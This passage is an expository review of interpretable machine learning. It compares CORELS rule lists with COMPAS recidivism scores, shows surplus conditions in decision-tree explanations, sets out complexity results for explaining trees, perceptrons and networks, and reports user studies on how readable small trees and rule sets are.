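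This certificate applies only to the training data, one value of λ and one set of candidate conditions. Angelino and colleagues chose the age bands themselves, so the proof does not show that a defendant's risk really drops at 24. They also warn that proving optimality with CORELS may be difficult when many relevant features are highly correlated. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) mentions SamRuLe, a later method from 2024 that reduces computation by learning from a sample of the data.

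### The comparison with COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues wanted to know whether a transparent model could be accurate enough to replace a secret one. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, and they counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Over ten rounds of training on most of the data and testing on the rest, the CORELS lists were right for 66.5% of defendants on average, and COMPAS for 66.0%. The difference is much smaller than the variation between rounds. (Most of these lists match the one that Rudin prints, except that one age band is 21 to 22 instead of 21 to 23.) Rudin adds that the two models have similar rates of false alarms and missed cases. When Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use only age and prior offences, it found the same two-rule list in every round, with similar accuracy.

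None of these models is very accurate. About 46% of the defendants reoffended, so a model that always predicted "no arrest" would have been right 54% of the time. Whether simple models can match complex ones in general is a separate dispute.

The models differ much more in what a judge can see. COMPAS gives the judge a number. Its formula is secret, but its maker has published an outline, which *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reproduces. The score for violent reoffending is a weighted sum of the defendant's age, the age at first arrest, and subscales for history of violence, work and education, and past noncompliance. The outline omits the weights and does not explain how questionnaire answers turn into subscales.

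Even the number of inputs is disputed. Rudin writes that COMPAS requires more than 130 factors. A 2018 study counted 137 inputs, but equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has only six and that most of the 137 measure a defendant's needs. Both sides may be partly right, since Rudin, Wang and Coker count 26 questionnaire items in the subscales for each score, in addition to the two ages.

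The number of answers matters because people have to enter them. Rudin calculates that if 1% of entries contain a typing error, more than half of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one. At the same rate, about a quarter of defendants would have an error in 28 entries, and 3% would have one in the three entries that the CORELS model needs.

A defendant can also check the three rules for such errors. If a 40-year-old man's file lists four prior offences instead of three, he can show that correcting the number changes the prediction. Rudin, Wang and Coker found people in Broward County with long criminal records and low COMPAS scores, but could not tell whether the low scores were mistakes. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) lists the difficulty of checking inputs among the problems with secret scores, along with possible due process violations.

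Judges also need to know what a prediction leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to take it into account themselves, though many may not know this. A judge who reads the three rules can see that none of them includes the current charge.

Much of this contrast comes from secrecy. Rudin notes that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be interpretable if its maker published it. Publishing a convolutional network would do much less to make it interpretable, because it has millions of unlabelled weights.

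### Applying the four tests

The three rules are faithful because a person reads the same conditions that the program checks, so there is no second model that could differ from the first. Explanations of secret models often rely on a second model, fitted to imitate the original. Rudin gives the example of an explanation model that predicts arrest from race. It could reproduce the original's predictions fairly accurately even if the original never uses race, because race correlates with age and criminal history in the data. Rudin suspects that ProPublica mistook correlation with race for dependence on race when it used a linear model to analyze COMPAS.

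When the model predicts arrest, a single matching rule is a complete reason for the prediction. Anyone who knows that a defendant has more than three prior offences can work out the output without knowing anything else. A complete reason for predicting "no arrest" has to show that none of the three rules matches.

Each rule covers everyone who meets its conditions, and the list is short enough to check in full. Its thresholds create three age groups and three groups by number of offences, so with two sexes there are 18 kinds of defendant. The model predicts arrest for ten of them. In Barbiero and colleagues' test, a person works out the output independently and compares it with the model's. For this list, that would take only 18 comparisons.

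The terms in the rules are familiar, but their meanings are less clear than they seem. Rudin writes "prior offenses", while Angelino and colleagues describe nearly the same lists as using prior convictions. A defendant with four charges and two convictions would need to know which is correct. Similarly, "arrest" in the printed rules means being charged with a new crime, according to Angelino and colleagues' definition. A sentence or two of definition would solve both problems but would not make a single pixel meaningful. Angelino and colleagues state that they did not design CORELS for raw images or other data whose features are not interpretable.

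### What the rules do not reveal

The rules show how the model reaches a prediction, but the conditions in them need not cause the predicted outcome. When a man with no record turns 21, his prediction changes from "arrest" to "no arrest", but that doesn't mean the birthday made him law-abiding. Sealing someone's old convictions could also change the prediction without changing the person. Angelino and colleagues warn against using their models to make policy, because the models are not causal and do not account for the consequences of wrong predictions.

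The rules also do not show whether errors are more common for some groups than others, so a reader needs the data to find out. When Angelino and colleagues offered CORELS the defendants' race as a feature, none of the optimal lists used it. Yet among people who did not reoffend, the lists wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for black defendants than for white ones, as COMPAS did. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had longer records, with 4.4 past crimes on average against 2.6.

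Vague features are a more basic problem. Another of the New York lists predicts "no weapon" for certain stops where the recorded reason was "furtive movements". The rule is easy to read, but what counts as furtive depends on the officer. Karp (2023), in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, criticises several widely used risk instruments for including defendants' abstract beliefs, associates and family relationships. A defendant wouldn't know what to dispute in a rule such as "IF criminal attitude THEN high risk", even if the rule were short, faithful and complete.

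A proxy feature can mislead even when its wording is clear. Rudin, Wang and Coker cite a COMPAS question about how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, which they see as a direct proxy for socioeconomic status. A rule with this condition might mostly separate poorer defendants from richer ones, even though it appears to be about job prospects.

### Rules that overlap

The Broward rules overlap without conflicting because they all predict the same thing. More generally, Yang and van Leeuwen note that conflicts cannot arise when a method learns rules for only one label and leaves everything else to the default. The flight rules conflict. For example, a plane that leaves a large hub in snow at 18:30 on 20 December satisfies both the rule that gives 72% and the one that gives 35%.

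Ranking the two rules would give the lower one a hidden exception, as in the earlier flu example. Yang and van Leeuwen argue that this is even harder to trace than the order of a rule list, because the printed rules don't show the ranking or which rules overlap.

Yang and van Leeuwen's own method pools the cases that either rule covers. This avoids the exception but doesn't make the two rules agree, so the prediction may be neither 72% nor 35%. They prove that overlaps between rules with dissimilar probabilities make the model fit worse, which pushes learning towards rules that agree where they overlap. If the two rules gave 70% and 72%, either would be a reasonable approximate explanation.

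### Rules that add up

Other methods let every matching rule contribute. RuleFit, which dates from 2008, extracts rules from a large collection of decision trees, gives each a weight, and adds up the weights of those that match. Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026), in *SR4-Fit*, propose a successor that uses the same kind of sum:

*s*(*x*) = Σ β*ⱼ* *Z*ⱼ(*x*).

For a rule, *Z*ⱼ(*x*) is 1 if the case *x* meets the rule's conditions and 0 otherwise, and β*ⱼ* is the rule's weight. The sum can also include ordinary features with their own weights. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)) then turns the score *s* into a probability. Suppose three rules match a defendant, with weights of 1.5, −0.4 and −0.6. The score is 0.5 and the probability is 62%. A reader could not get this probability from any one of the rules, and two of them lower it.

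Krishnamoorthy looked for such problems in models that RuleFit and two related methods had learned from five data sets. FIGS adds up the outputs of a small number of trees, and SIRUS combines rules that recur across many trees. All three produced overlapping rules with opposite effects:

| Method | Example of opposite effects | Components that count towards one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | Crabs: −1.23 and +0.17 | 6.7 to 19.2 matching rules on average, at most 35 |
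| FIGS | Hepatitis: +0.192 and −0.022 | 1 to 18 leaves, one per tree |
| SIRUS | Postoperative patients: −0.091 and +0.048 | All 10 rules, whether or not their conditions hold |

The two crab rules set slightly different upper limits on the same three features. Each covers 38 training cases, and they share 36 of them. For those 36, the two weights add up to −1.06 before counting any other rules. Someone who read only the rule with the positive weight would get the direction of the combined effect wrong. The same model contains seven rules about two of these features, many of them nested, so the effect builds up in steps with no clear boundary.

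Krishnamoorthy points out that none of this is a mathematical error. The examples come from a single split of each data set, so they show that such conflicts occur but not how common they are. They also support Krishnamoorthy's own alternative, which allows each variable in only one tree. Across twelve data sets, RuleFit models averaged 78 conditions and the alternative's averaged 72, so the two differ mostly in how their rules overlap. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that counting conditions does not measure the effort a person needs, and that user studies would be needed to measure it.

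A sum can still be easy to read if it has few terms and simple weights. Rudin prints a scoring system for the risk of arrest within three years of release, with five lines that each add or subtract one point. Someone released at 22 with no prior arrests scores 1, which corresponds to a risk of 50%. Someone released at 30 with no prior arrests scores 0, which corresponds to a risk of 26.9%. A reader has to check all five lines to get the result, but this takes only a few seconds.

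## Why is a small decision tree readable, and what has been proved about it?

With a scoring system, a reader has to check every line for every case. A decision tree takes less reading, because each case meets only the tests on one path. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, analyse a small tree from a textbook. It predicts whether someone will read or skip a post in an online discussion:

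```
Is the post long?
  yes: skips
  no:  Does it start a new thread?
         yes: reads
         no:  Is the author known?
                yes: reads
                no:  skips
```

A reader needs only the top line of the tree to find the prediction for a long post. For a short follow-up by a known author, the path has three conditions that together guarantee the prediction "reads", so the path is a faithful and complete local reason. The whole tree is the global description, and its four leaves cover four, two, one and one of the eight possible kinds of post.

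Unlike the rules in a set, the leaves of a tree cannot conflict, because any two paths split at some test where one requires the answer "yes" and the other "no". Izza and colleagues explicitly assume that every case fits exactly one path, because this is occasionally untrue of real trees. Some learning programs produce branches that no case can reach, and one well-known example tree has inputs that fit none of its paths.

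Writing out the paths turns the tree into rules:

```
IF the post is long                                      THEN skips
IF it is short AND starts a new thread                   THEN reads
IF it is short AND a follow-up AND the author is known   THEN reads
IF it is short AND a follow-up AND the author is unknown THEN skips
```

These rules can be listed in any order, and they need no ranking or default. But some of their conditions serve only to keep the rules from overlapping.

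### Sufficient reasons

Like rule lists, trees have sufficient reasons, which are sets of features whose values fix the output whatever the other features are. A set *S* is a sufficient reason for the output of a case *v* if *b*(*x*) = *b*(*v*) for every input *x* that has the same values as *v* on *S*. It is minimal if removing any one feature from *S* would break this guarantee.

A path is always a sufficient reason, but it may not be minimal. For the short follow-up by a known author, the thread makes no difference. If the post had started a new thread, the prediction would still be "reads", one test earlier. "It is short and the author is known" is therefore enough. Similarly, "it is a follow-up and the author is unknown" is enough to predict "skips", because long posts get that label anyway. Without the surplus conditions, the rules are:

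```
IF the post is long                             THEN skips
IF it is short AND starts a new thread          THEN reads
IF it is short AND the author is known          THEN reads
IF it is a follow-up AND the author is unknown  THEN skips
```

The shorter rules overlap. A short post by a known author that starts a new thread satisfies both rules for "reads". The rules cannot conflict, because each one on its own correctly describes the tree's output.

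Each path in the loan tree has two conditions, and neither is surplus, because dropping either one would let in applicants with the opposite label. Even so, the path is not always the only minimal reason for a decision. For example, an applicant with an income of 42,000, one missed payment and a guarantor is approved on a path that consists of the income and the missed payment. But the guarantor and the missed payment would also be enough, since the policy approves such an applicant at any income. No path in the tree contains this pair. Izza and colleagues set such reasons aside because they give little insight into why all the cases at a leaf get their label. The applicant might still prefer the guarantor reason, because it guarantees approval even after a loss of income.

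### A chain of tests

The gap between a path and a minimal reason can be as large as we like. Suppose that a fire alarm has a smoke sensor in each of four rooms and sounds if any of them detects smoke. As a tree, the policy is a chain:

```
Smoke in room 1?
  yes: alarm
  no:  Smoke in room 2?
         yes: alarm
         no:  Smoke in room 3?
                yes: alarm
                no:  Smoke in room 4?
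                       yes: alarm
                       no:  no alarm
```

If there is smoke only in room 4, the path has four conditions: no smoke in rooms 1, 2 and 3, and smoke in room 4. The last condition alone is enough to set off the alarm. The other three are true, but someone who reads them as part of the reason might think that the clear rooms helped to set it off.

With *n* rooms, the policy is the formula "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or … or *x*ₙ". The last path to an alarm has *n* conditions, although *x*ₙ = 1 alone suffices. Izza and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can avoid this redundancy if its tree must be correct for every input. Whichever sensor the tree tests at the root, "yes" determines the output, while "no" leaves the same problem with one fewer sensor. The tree is therefore always a chain with *n* leaves for "alarm" and one for "no alarm", and the order of the tests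 only affects which room comes last.

How much this matters depends on the inputs. Fires are rare, so an alarm usually means smoke in a single room. If that room is equally likely to be any of them, the average path to an alarm has 2.5 conditions with four rooms and 10.5 with twenty, although one condition is enough for the alarm. If instead every sensor were equally likely to report smoke or not, only one input in 16 would reach the last alarm leaf in the four-room tree, and only one in 1,024 with ten rooms.

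A rule set avoids the problem because it can give each room its own rule ("IF smoke in room 4 THEN alarm") and leave "no alarm" as the default. These rules overlap when two rooms have smoke, which the leaves of a tree cannot do. The tree's path to "no alarm" has no surplus conditions, because all four rooms must be clear.

### How common surplus conditions are

Izza and colleagues also prove that a tree has no surplus conditions exactly when its paths, written as rules, form a rule set with no overlaps and no removable conditions. Few functions can be written this way, so Izza and colleagues expect such trees to be extremely rare in practice.

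They tested this on 67 public data sets with two learning programs. One, Interpretable AI, is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. The other, ITI (Incremental Tree Induction), is older and often builds deeper trees.

| | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of paths with surplus conditions | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Average share of possible inputs on those paths | 20.1% | 37.7% |
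| Highest share of possible inputs in any one tree | 89% | 98% |

The shares in the lower two rows count every combination of feature values, including combinations that may never occur, so the share of real cases could be higher or lower. Trees without surplus features are more common than the theory suggests. Of the 30 Interpretable AI trees for which the paper prints results, three have no surplus features, and one of these has 61 paths. In the other 27, on average between 17% and 45% of the features on affected paths are surplus, depending on the tree. Since each path has at most six tests, this usually means one or two unnecessary conditions.

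The surplus is much larger in deep trees. One path in an ITI tree for thyroid data has a length of 40, while its minimal reasons contain five or six features. Some of this difference may arise because ITI trees often test the same feature several times on one path. Izza and colleagues also checked 24 example trees from textbooks and papers, and every one has at least one path with a surplus condition.

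Optimal sparse trees might seem immune, because their learning algorithms search for the best balance between few errors and few leaves. In four such trees, from the programs OSDT and GOSDT, between 55% and 75% of the paths have surplus conditions. One of them predicts from the final board of a game of tic-tac-toe whether the player with the crosses has won:

```
Is x in the centre?
  yes: x wins
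  no:  Is x in the top left corner?
         yes: Is x in the bottom left corner?
                yes: x wins
                no:  Is x in the top right corner?
                       yes: x wins
                       no:  x does not win
         no:  Is x in the bottom right corner?
                no:  x does not win
                yes: Is x in the bottom left corner?
                       yes: x wins
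                       no:  Is x in the top right corner?
                              yes: x wins
                              no:  x does not win
```

The longest path to a win has five conditions: x is in the bottom right and top right corners, but not in the centre, top left or bottom left. The two corners that x holds are enough. The other three conditions are odd reasons for a win, since they describe squares x does not hold.

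The tree as a whole is also more complicated than the function it computes. It predicts a win exactly when x holds the centre, or at least one corner on each diagonal. That sentence is much easier to remember than the eight leaves. The tree is longer because it first has to test one diagonal and then repeat the tests for the other diagonal on two separate branches. Penalising leaves does not remove this repetition if no smaller tree is as accurate. (The prediction is right for only 83% of boards, so the sentence describes the model and not the rules of the game.)

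Surplus conditions can be more troubling when the prediction is about a person. Another of the four trees predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It predicts that a 20-year-old man with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes will reoffend, and the path to that prediction includes the absence of juvenile crimes. His clean juvenile record makes no difference, because the tree would predict the same if he had juvenile crimes. But if a court gave him the path as the reason, that clean record would appear to count against him.

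### Removing the surplus

Izza and colleagues also offer a remedy. Their simplest algorithm starts with all the features on a path and releases them one at a time, allowing each released feature to take any value. If this opens a route to a leaf with a different label, the algorithm fixes the feature again. Otherwise it leaves the feature out permanently. Each check takes a single pass through the tree, so the total work grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features. The algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, which computer scientists generally regard as fast.

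For the five-condition path in the tic-tac-toe tree, there are three leaves to keep out of reach:

| Leaf for "x does not win" | Tests on which it differs from the path |
|---|---|
| No x in the centre, top left or bottom right | Bottom right |
| x in the bottom right only | Top right |
| x in the top left, but not in the centre, bottom left or top right | Top left, top right |

The bottom right corner has to stay fixed, because it alone blocks the leaf in the top row. The top right corner has to stay for the same reason, and it also blocks the leaf in the bottom row. The algorithm can drop the other three.

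In the experiments with Interpretable AI, removing the surplus from a tree took 0.06 seconds on average, while training it took 70 seconds. For ITI trees, it took 0.29 seconds on average and never more than 5.4 seconds to remove the surplus.

A path can have more than one minimal reason, and the order in which the algorithm releases the features determines which one it finds. For one path with ten tests, Izza and colleagues found 39 minimal reasons, each with two to four features. The algorithm could return a reason with four features even though one with two exists.

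The method also leaves the range of values in each condition unchanged. For the 20-year-old defendant, it produces "two or three prior offences, and aged 25 or under". The tree also predicts reoffending for anyone with more than three offences, so "two or more" would be just as correct and cover more people. Izza and colleagues left this extension to later work. In the survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), Marques-Silva describes methods that widen the ranges this way and calls the results inflated explanations.

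### Are trees still interpretable?

Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means succinct explanations, "decision trees ought not be deemed interpretable". They worry that in medicine, for example, unnecessary conditions in an explanation could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter for the diagnosis. Marques-Silva repeats the objection against those who regard the model as its own explanation, under the heading of a "misconception of interpretability".

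The conclusion holds only under its stated condition. A path with surplus conditions is still faithful and complete, but it covers fewer inputs than it would without them. In the fire alarm, the four-condition path covers one input in 16, while "smoke in room 4" covers half of them. A reader who has only the path may therefore wrongly assume that a small change in the case would change the output. But someone checking the program's steps needs the whole path, including the surplus conditions.

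The speed of the algorithms also weakens the objection. Izza and colleagues themselves suggest that trees deserve to be called interpretable because a computer can find rigorous explanations for them efficiently, not because their paths are short. In a tree as small as the one about online posts, a reader can find the surplus conditions by eye. In a tree with hundreds of leaves, the reader has to rely on a program, but can still check its answer by following every branch that the reason leaves open and looking at the labels on the leaves.

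### Comparing trees and networks by computation

If fast explanation is what makes a model interpretable, we can compare kinds of model by how hard they are to explain. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, do this for models whose features and output are all yes or no. They count one class of models as more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if answering that question is computationally easier. There are three main questions:

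- What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to flip the output?
- What is the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the one with the fewest features?
- If some features are fixed and the rest are open, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a "yes"? Barceló and colleagues call this counting completions.

The loan policy refuses one applicant because of a low income and no guarantor, despite a perfect payment record. The smallest change that would bring approval is to one feature, either adding a guarantor or raising the income. The smallest sufficient reason for the refusal has two features, the low income and the missing guarantor. The low income alone is not sufficient, because the policy approves two of the four possible combinations of the other two features.

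Barceló and colleagues compare free binary decision diagrams, perceptrons and multilayer networks. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that branches may merge again and no path may test a feature twice. Every decision tree that does not repeat a test on a path is such a diagram. A perceptron is a linear model that outputs "yes" if its weighted sum reaches a threshold. A multilayer network stacks several layers of such sums with ReLU between them.

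| Question | Tree-like diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

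A computer can quickly verify a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case. For coNP-complete problems, it can quickly verify a "no" answer. For example, a single counterexample proves that a proposed reason is not sufficient. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because computer scientists believe they would remain hard even for a machine that could solve NP-complete problems instantly. #P-complete problems involve counting all the solutions instead of finding one, and most researchers believe they are at least as hard as Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems.

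Trees are easier because a computer can work upwards from the leaves. To find the smallest change for the refused applicant, it gives every "approve" leaf the value 0 and every "refuse" leaf the value infinity. At each test, it takes the smaller of two numbers: the value of the branch the applicant follows, or the value of the other branch plus one. The guarantor test gets 1, because the applicant is on the branch to "refuse" and would have to change one feature to get to "approve". The test for missed payments gets 0. At the root, both numbers are 1, so the smallest change is one feature.

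No such shortcut is known for networks, because they can compute any logical circuit. When the inputs are 0 or 1, ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) is 1 only if both are 1, so it computes "and". ReLU(1 − *x*) computes "not". These units can be combined to build any circuit, and counting the completions for such a network means counting the inputs that make the circuit output 1.

In every row, tree-like diagrams are easier than multilayer networks, assuming that the complexity classes differ as most researchers believe. This gives some support to the common view that trees are more interpretable. Between trees and perceptrons, neither is easier in every row. Counting is easier for trees, while finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for perceptrons, because a program can rank the features by how strongly they push towards the output and keep only as many of the top ones as it needs. For trees,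 finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete. The fast algorithm of Izza and colleagues is consistent with this because it finds a reason from which no feature can be removed, which may not be the smallest.

Barceló and colleagues also prove that the smallest change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, given a further assumption from complexity theory and a limit on the precision of the weights. They do not treat convolutional networks separately. But a convolutional network whose filters are as large as the picture is an ordinary multilayer network, so convolutional networks as a class are at least as hard to explain. These proofs do not show whether small filters make the task easier.

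### What the complexity results leave out

The classes in the table describe how long a computer needs, not how long a reader needs. For example, a computer can easily find the smallest sufficient reason for a prediction by a perceptron with 10,000 pixels as its features, but this reason may consist of thousands of pixels. Barceló and colleagues explicitly do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, which most researchers tie to human judgement. They study only whether a formal measure agrees with the common view. Their three questions also concern single predictions, not the whole model.

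"Polynomial" also means polynomial in the size of the model, and a tree may have to be much larger than a network that computes the same function. For example, a tree needs over a million leaves to determine whether the number of "yes" answers among 20 features is even, while a network can do this with a modest number of units. Following one path through such a tree is quick, but the whole tree is too large for anyone to read.

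The hardness results concern the worst case. Marques-Silva warns that this is not the same as difficulty in practice, since logic solvers have become very good at many problems that are hard in theory. They can efficiently explain rule lists and random forests (large collections of trees that vote), though both are hard in the worst case. According to the same survey, medium-sized and large neural networks have remained difficult for these solvers since the first attempts in 2019, although some recent methods make progress by considering only inputs within a set distance of the case being explained. Trees therefore seem easier to explain than networks in practice as well as in theory, at least when the explanation must have a logical guarantee.

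### Counting only realistic inputs

A sufficient reason has to hold for every possible input, including unrealistic ones. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a tree that sorts small images into the digits 0 and 1. A handful of pixels may be enough to identify a 0 among images of digits, but they are not a sufficient reason if filling in the other pixels with part of a cat picture would make the tree output 1.

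The remedy is to count only realistic inputs. A second model π, the detector, outputs 1 for inputs it classifies as realistic. A set of features is then a sufficient reason if every input that matches the case on those features, and for which π outputs 1, gets the same label as the case. This can make reasons shorter. Suppose the bank's website turns away low earners without a guarantor before they can apply. For everyone who can still apply, "no more than one missed payment" is now enough for approval, whatever their income.

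Amir and colleagues prove that the choice of detector can determine how hard a model is to explain. If the detector is a multilayer network, all three questions become as hard for a tree as they are for a network. For the tree, finding the smallest change goes from polynomial time to NP-complete, finding the smallest sufficient reason goes from NP-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and counting completions goes from polynomial time to #P-complete.

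An extreme case makes this plausible. Suppose a tree labels one input "yes" and all others "no". Any change to that input flips the label, so the smallest realistic change leads to the nearest other input that the detector accepts. Finding that other input depends only on the detector, so the tree's simplicity doesn't help.

Despite this result, realistic explanations of trees are not always hard. If the detector is also a tree-like diagram, a computer can merge it with the model into a single diagram in polynomial time, and the questions are no harder than before. Perceptrons lack this property, and finding the smallest change for one perceptron becomes NP-complete when another perceptron is the detector. Izza and colleagues mention another easy case, in which the restrictions on inputs are simple if-then rules. The website's rule, "if the income is low, there is a guarantor", is one of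 these, so the bank could take it into account and still explain its tree quickly.

For tabular data, such rules may often be good enough. For photographs, no one can write a short list of rules for what is realistic, and practical detectors are usually large networks. A decision tree that takes pixels as input would therefore lose much of its computational advantage if users wanted explanations restricted to realistic images. Amir and colleagues add that detectors only approximate the set of realistic inputs, and that their results, like those of Barceló and colleagues, concern the worst case.

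### Trees, rule sets and rule lists

The fire alarm made rule sets look better than trees, since each rule was a minimal reason by itself. In general, however, minimal reasons are harder to compute for rule sets. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* compares the models in detail and asks which properties of a model make it hard to explain:

| Task | Decision trees | Rule sets and rule lists |
|---|---|---|
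| Find a minimal sufficient reason | Polynomial time | coNP-hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | coNP-hard |
| Find the smallest change | Polynomial time | NP-hard |

The difference comes from checking whether a proposed reason is sufficient. For a tree, the computer removes the branches that the reason rules out and looks at the remaining leaves. If they all have the same label, the reason is sufficient. For a rule set, several rules may together cover every case, although none of them does so alone:

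```
IF there is a guarantor AND income is 30,000 or more  THEN approve
IF there is no guarantor                              THEN approve
IF income is below 30,000                             THEN approve
Default: refuse
```

This policy approves everyone and never uses its default, so no condition is necessary for an approval. Someone reading the rules one at a time would not notice this. It is easy to work out with three rules, but with hundreds of rules and features it can be a hard logical problem, even if every rule is short.

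The same analysis identifies cases where the computation is manageable. For rule sets and lists, the running time grows explosively only with the number of rules, so a model with few rules is manageable even if it has many features. Finding the smallest change is also manageable if the rules are short and only a few features have to change. With at most *a* conditions per rule and at most *k* changes, the time grows with *a*ᵏ times the square of the model's size. For three conditions and two changes, *a*ᵏ is 9.

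A computer can find very short reasons for a tree's output by trying every combination of features. With 30 features, there are 4,525 sets of one, two or three, and each is quick to check against the tree. The number of combinations rises steeply for longer reasons, and the proofs imply that probably no algorithm can avoid this entirely. But a reason with ten conditions would be of limited use to a reader anyway.

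A single tree's advantage disappears when more than a few trees vote. A computer can merge a few trees into one by attaching a copy of the next tree to every leaf of the previous one and labelling the final leaves by majority vote. Three trees with ten leaves each become one tree with up to 1,000 leaves, which a computer can still explain easily, but a hundred such trees would need up to 10¹⁰⁰ leaves. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* proves that for large collections, finding even a minimal sufficient reason is coNP-hard, although each tree may be small enough to read at a glance.

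## How small must a rule set or tree be, and what does that cost?

Even a single tree can be too large to read. Lipton concluded in 2016 that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", because unwieldy rule lists and deep trees may be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. The toy stripe network, for example, has 18 filter weights, and a few sentences are enough to describe its two filters and two scores, while few trees with a thousand leaves can be described that briefly.

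However, a tree's size can mean its total number of nodes or the length of its paths from root to leaf. Lipton points out that the number of nodes may grow much faster than the path length, and suggests that simulatability may therefore come in two kinds, one for the whole model and one for a single prediction. If every path in a tree has ten tests, the tree has 1,024 leaves. With twenty tests, it has over a million, but a person can still label any one case by answering twenty questions. A tree with few leaves can also have a long path. The fire alarm with twenty rooms has only 21 leaves, but its longest path has twenty tests.

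Lipton accepts that people will disagree about how much time is reasonable for working through a model, but argues that they can disagree by only a few orders of magnitude because human cognition is so limited. That range is still wide enough to include both a tree with five leaves and one with five hundred. Several research groups have tried to narrow the range by giving people models to read.

### Trees with three to eleven leaves

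Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people in Slovenia and Croatia up to 98 questions about small decision trees. Most were students or data-mining researchers. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish, using features such as feathers, milk and the number of legs. Only 52 people answered all the questions, while the other 17 stopped after the first task. There were four tasks with right and wrong answers:

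| Task | What people had to do | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Explain | Say which features would have to change to put the animal in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Discover | Find an unusual property in a class, such as a bird that cannot fly | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

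(The second task also needed more mouse clicks than the others, which accounts for some of the extra time.)

People then rated how comprehensible eleven of the trees were as a whole. The average ratings correlated strongly with the number of leaves (0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship), but less with tree depth (0.57) and the number of branches at each test (0.17). When Piltaver and colleagues showed people a tree with four leaves next to one with ten, over 90% found the smaller one more comprehensible.

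How long a question took depended most on its depth, meaning the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to reach to answer it, and less on the number of leaves. In the classification task, greater question depth significantly increased answering time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but only when the question wasn't trivial. This fits Lipton's distinction, because a person has to look at all of a tree to judge it as a whole but can ignore most of the branches when classifying one animal.

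A tree is therefore easier to use if its most common cases need few tests. In the tree about online posts, long posts need one test, short posts that start a thread need two, and short follow-ups need three. If these groups make up 70%, 15% and 15% of posts, a reader needs 0.7 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.45 tests on average. If they make up 10%, 15% and 75%, the same tree requires 2.65 tests on average.

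The way a tree looks on the page can matter as much as its size. On a scale where 3 means "much more comprehensible" and 0 means no difference, people preferred a drawn tree to a plain-text version by 2.31 on average. They preferred four leaves to ten by 1.92, and meaningful names for features and classes to meaningless ones by 1.54. These ratings are opinions, and the advantage of drawing may be somewhat exaggerated because people had already spent most of the survey working with drawn trees. Piltaver and colleagues also found that adding "not" to a statement made it harder to check, and that this had a larger effect than extra depth, leaves or branches.

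Readers also differ. Data-mining experts answered 89% of the discovery questions correctly and students only 64%, though the students had taken at least an introductory course on the subject.

The correlation of 0.97 comes from only eleven trees, none of which people rated as difficult on average. Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying the results to large trees. The experiment shows that fewer leaves are better within this range, but it doesn't show at what size a tree becomes unreadable.

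### What makes a rule set slow to read

The most detailed evidence on rule sets comes from Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments, 150 for each, and kept 367. They excluded almost all the others for failing practice questions, and six for taking over five minutes on one question. Participants read rules about which meals or medicines suited aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

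Lage and colleagues wrote the rule sets by hand and varied one or two properties at a time. Among people who answered correctly, these were the estimated effects on the time per question:

| Change to the rule set | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
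| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

A new concept therefore added about as much time as five or six extra lines. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance in either setting, and the effect of extra lines passed a strict statistical test only for medicines.

A concept here is a combination of conditions that occurs more than once. The rules can either spell it out each time or define a name for it. The loan policy could use a name like this:

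```
"Reliable" means income is 30,000 or more AND missed payments are 0 or 1
IF the applicant is reliable                          THEN approve
IF income is below 30,000 AND there is a guarantor    THEN approve
Default: refuse
```

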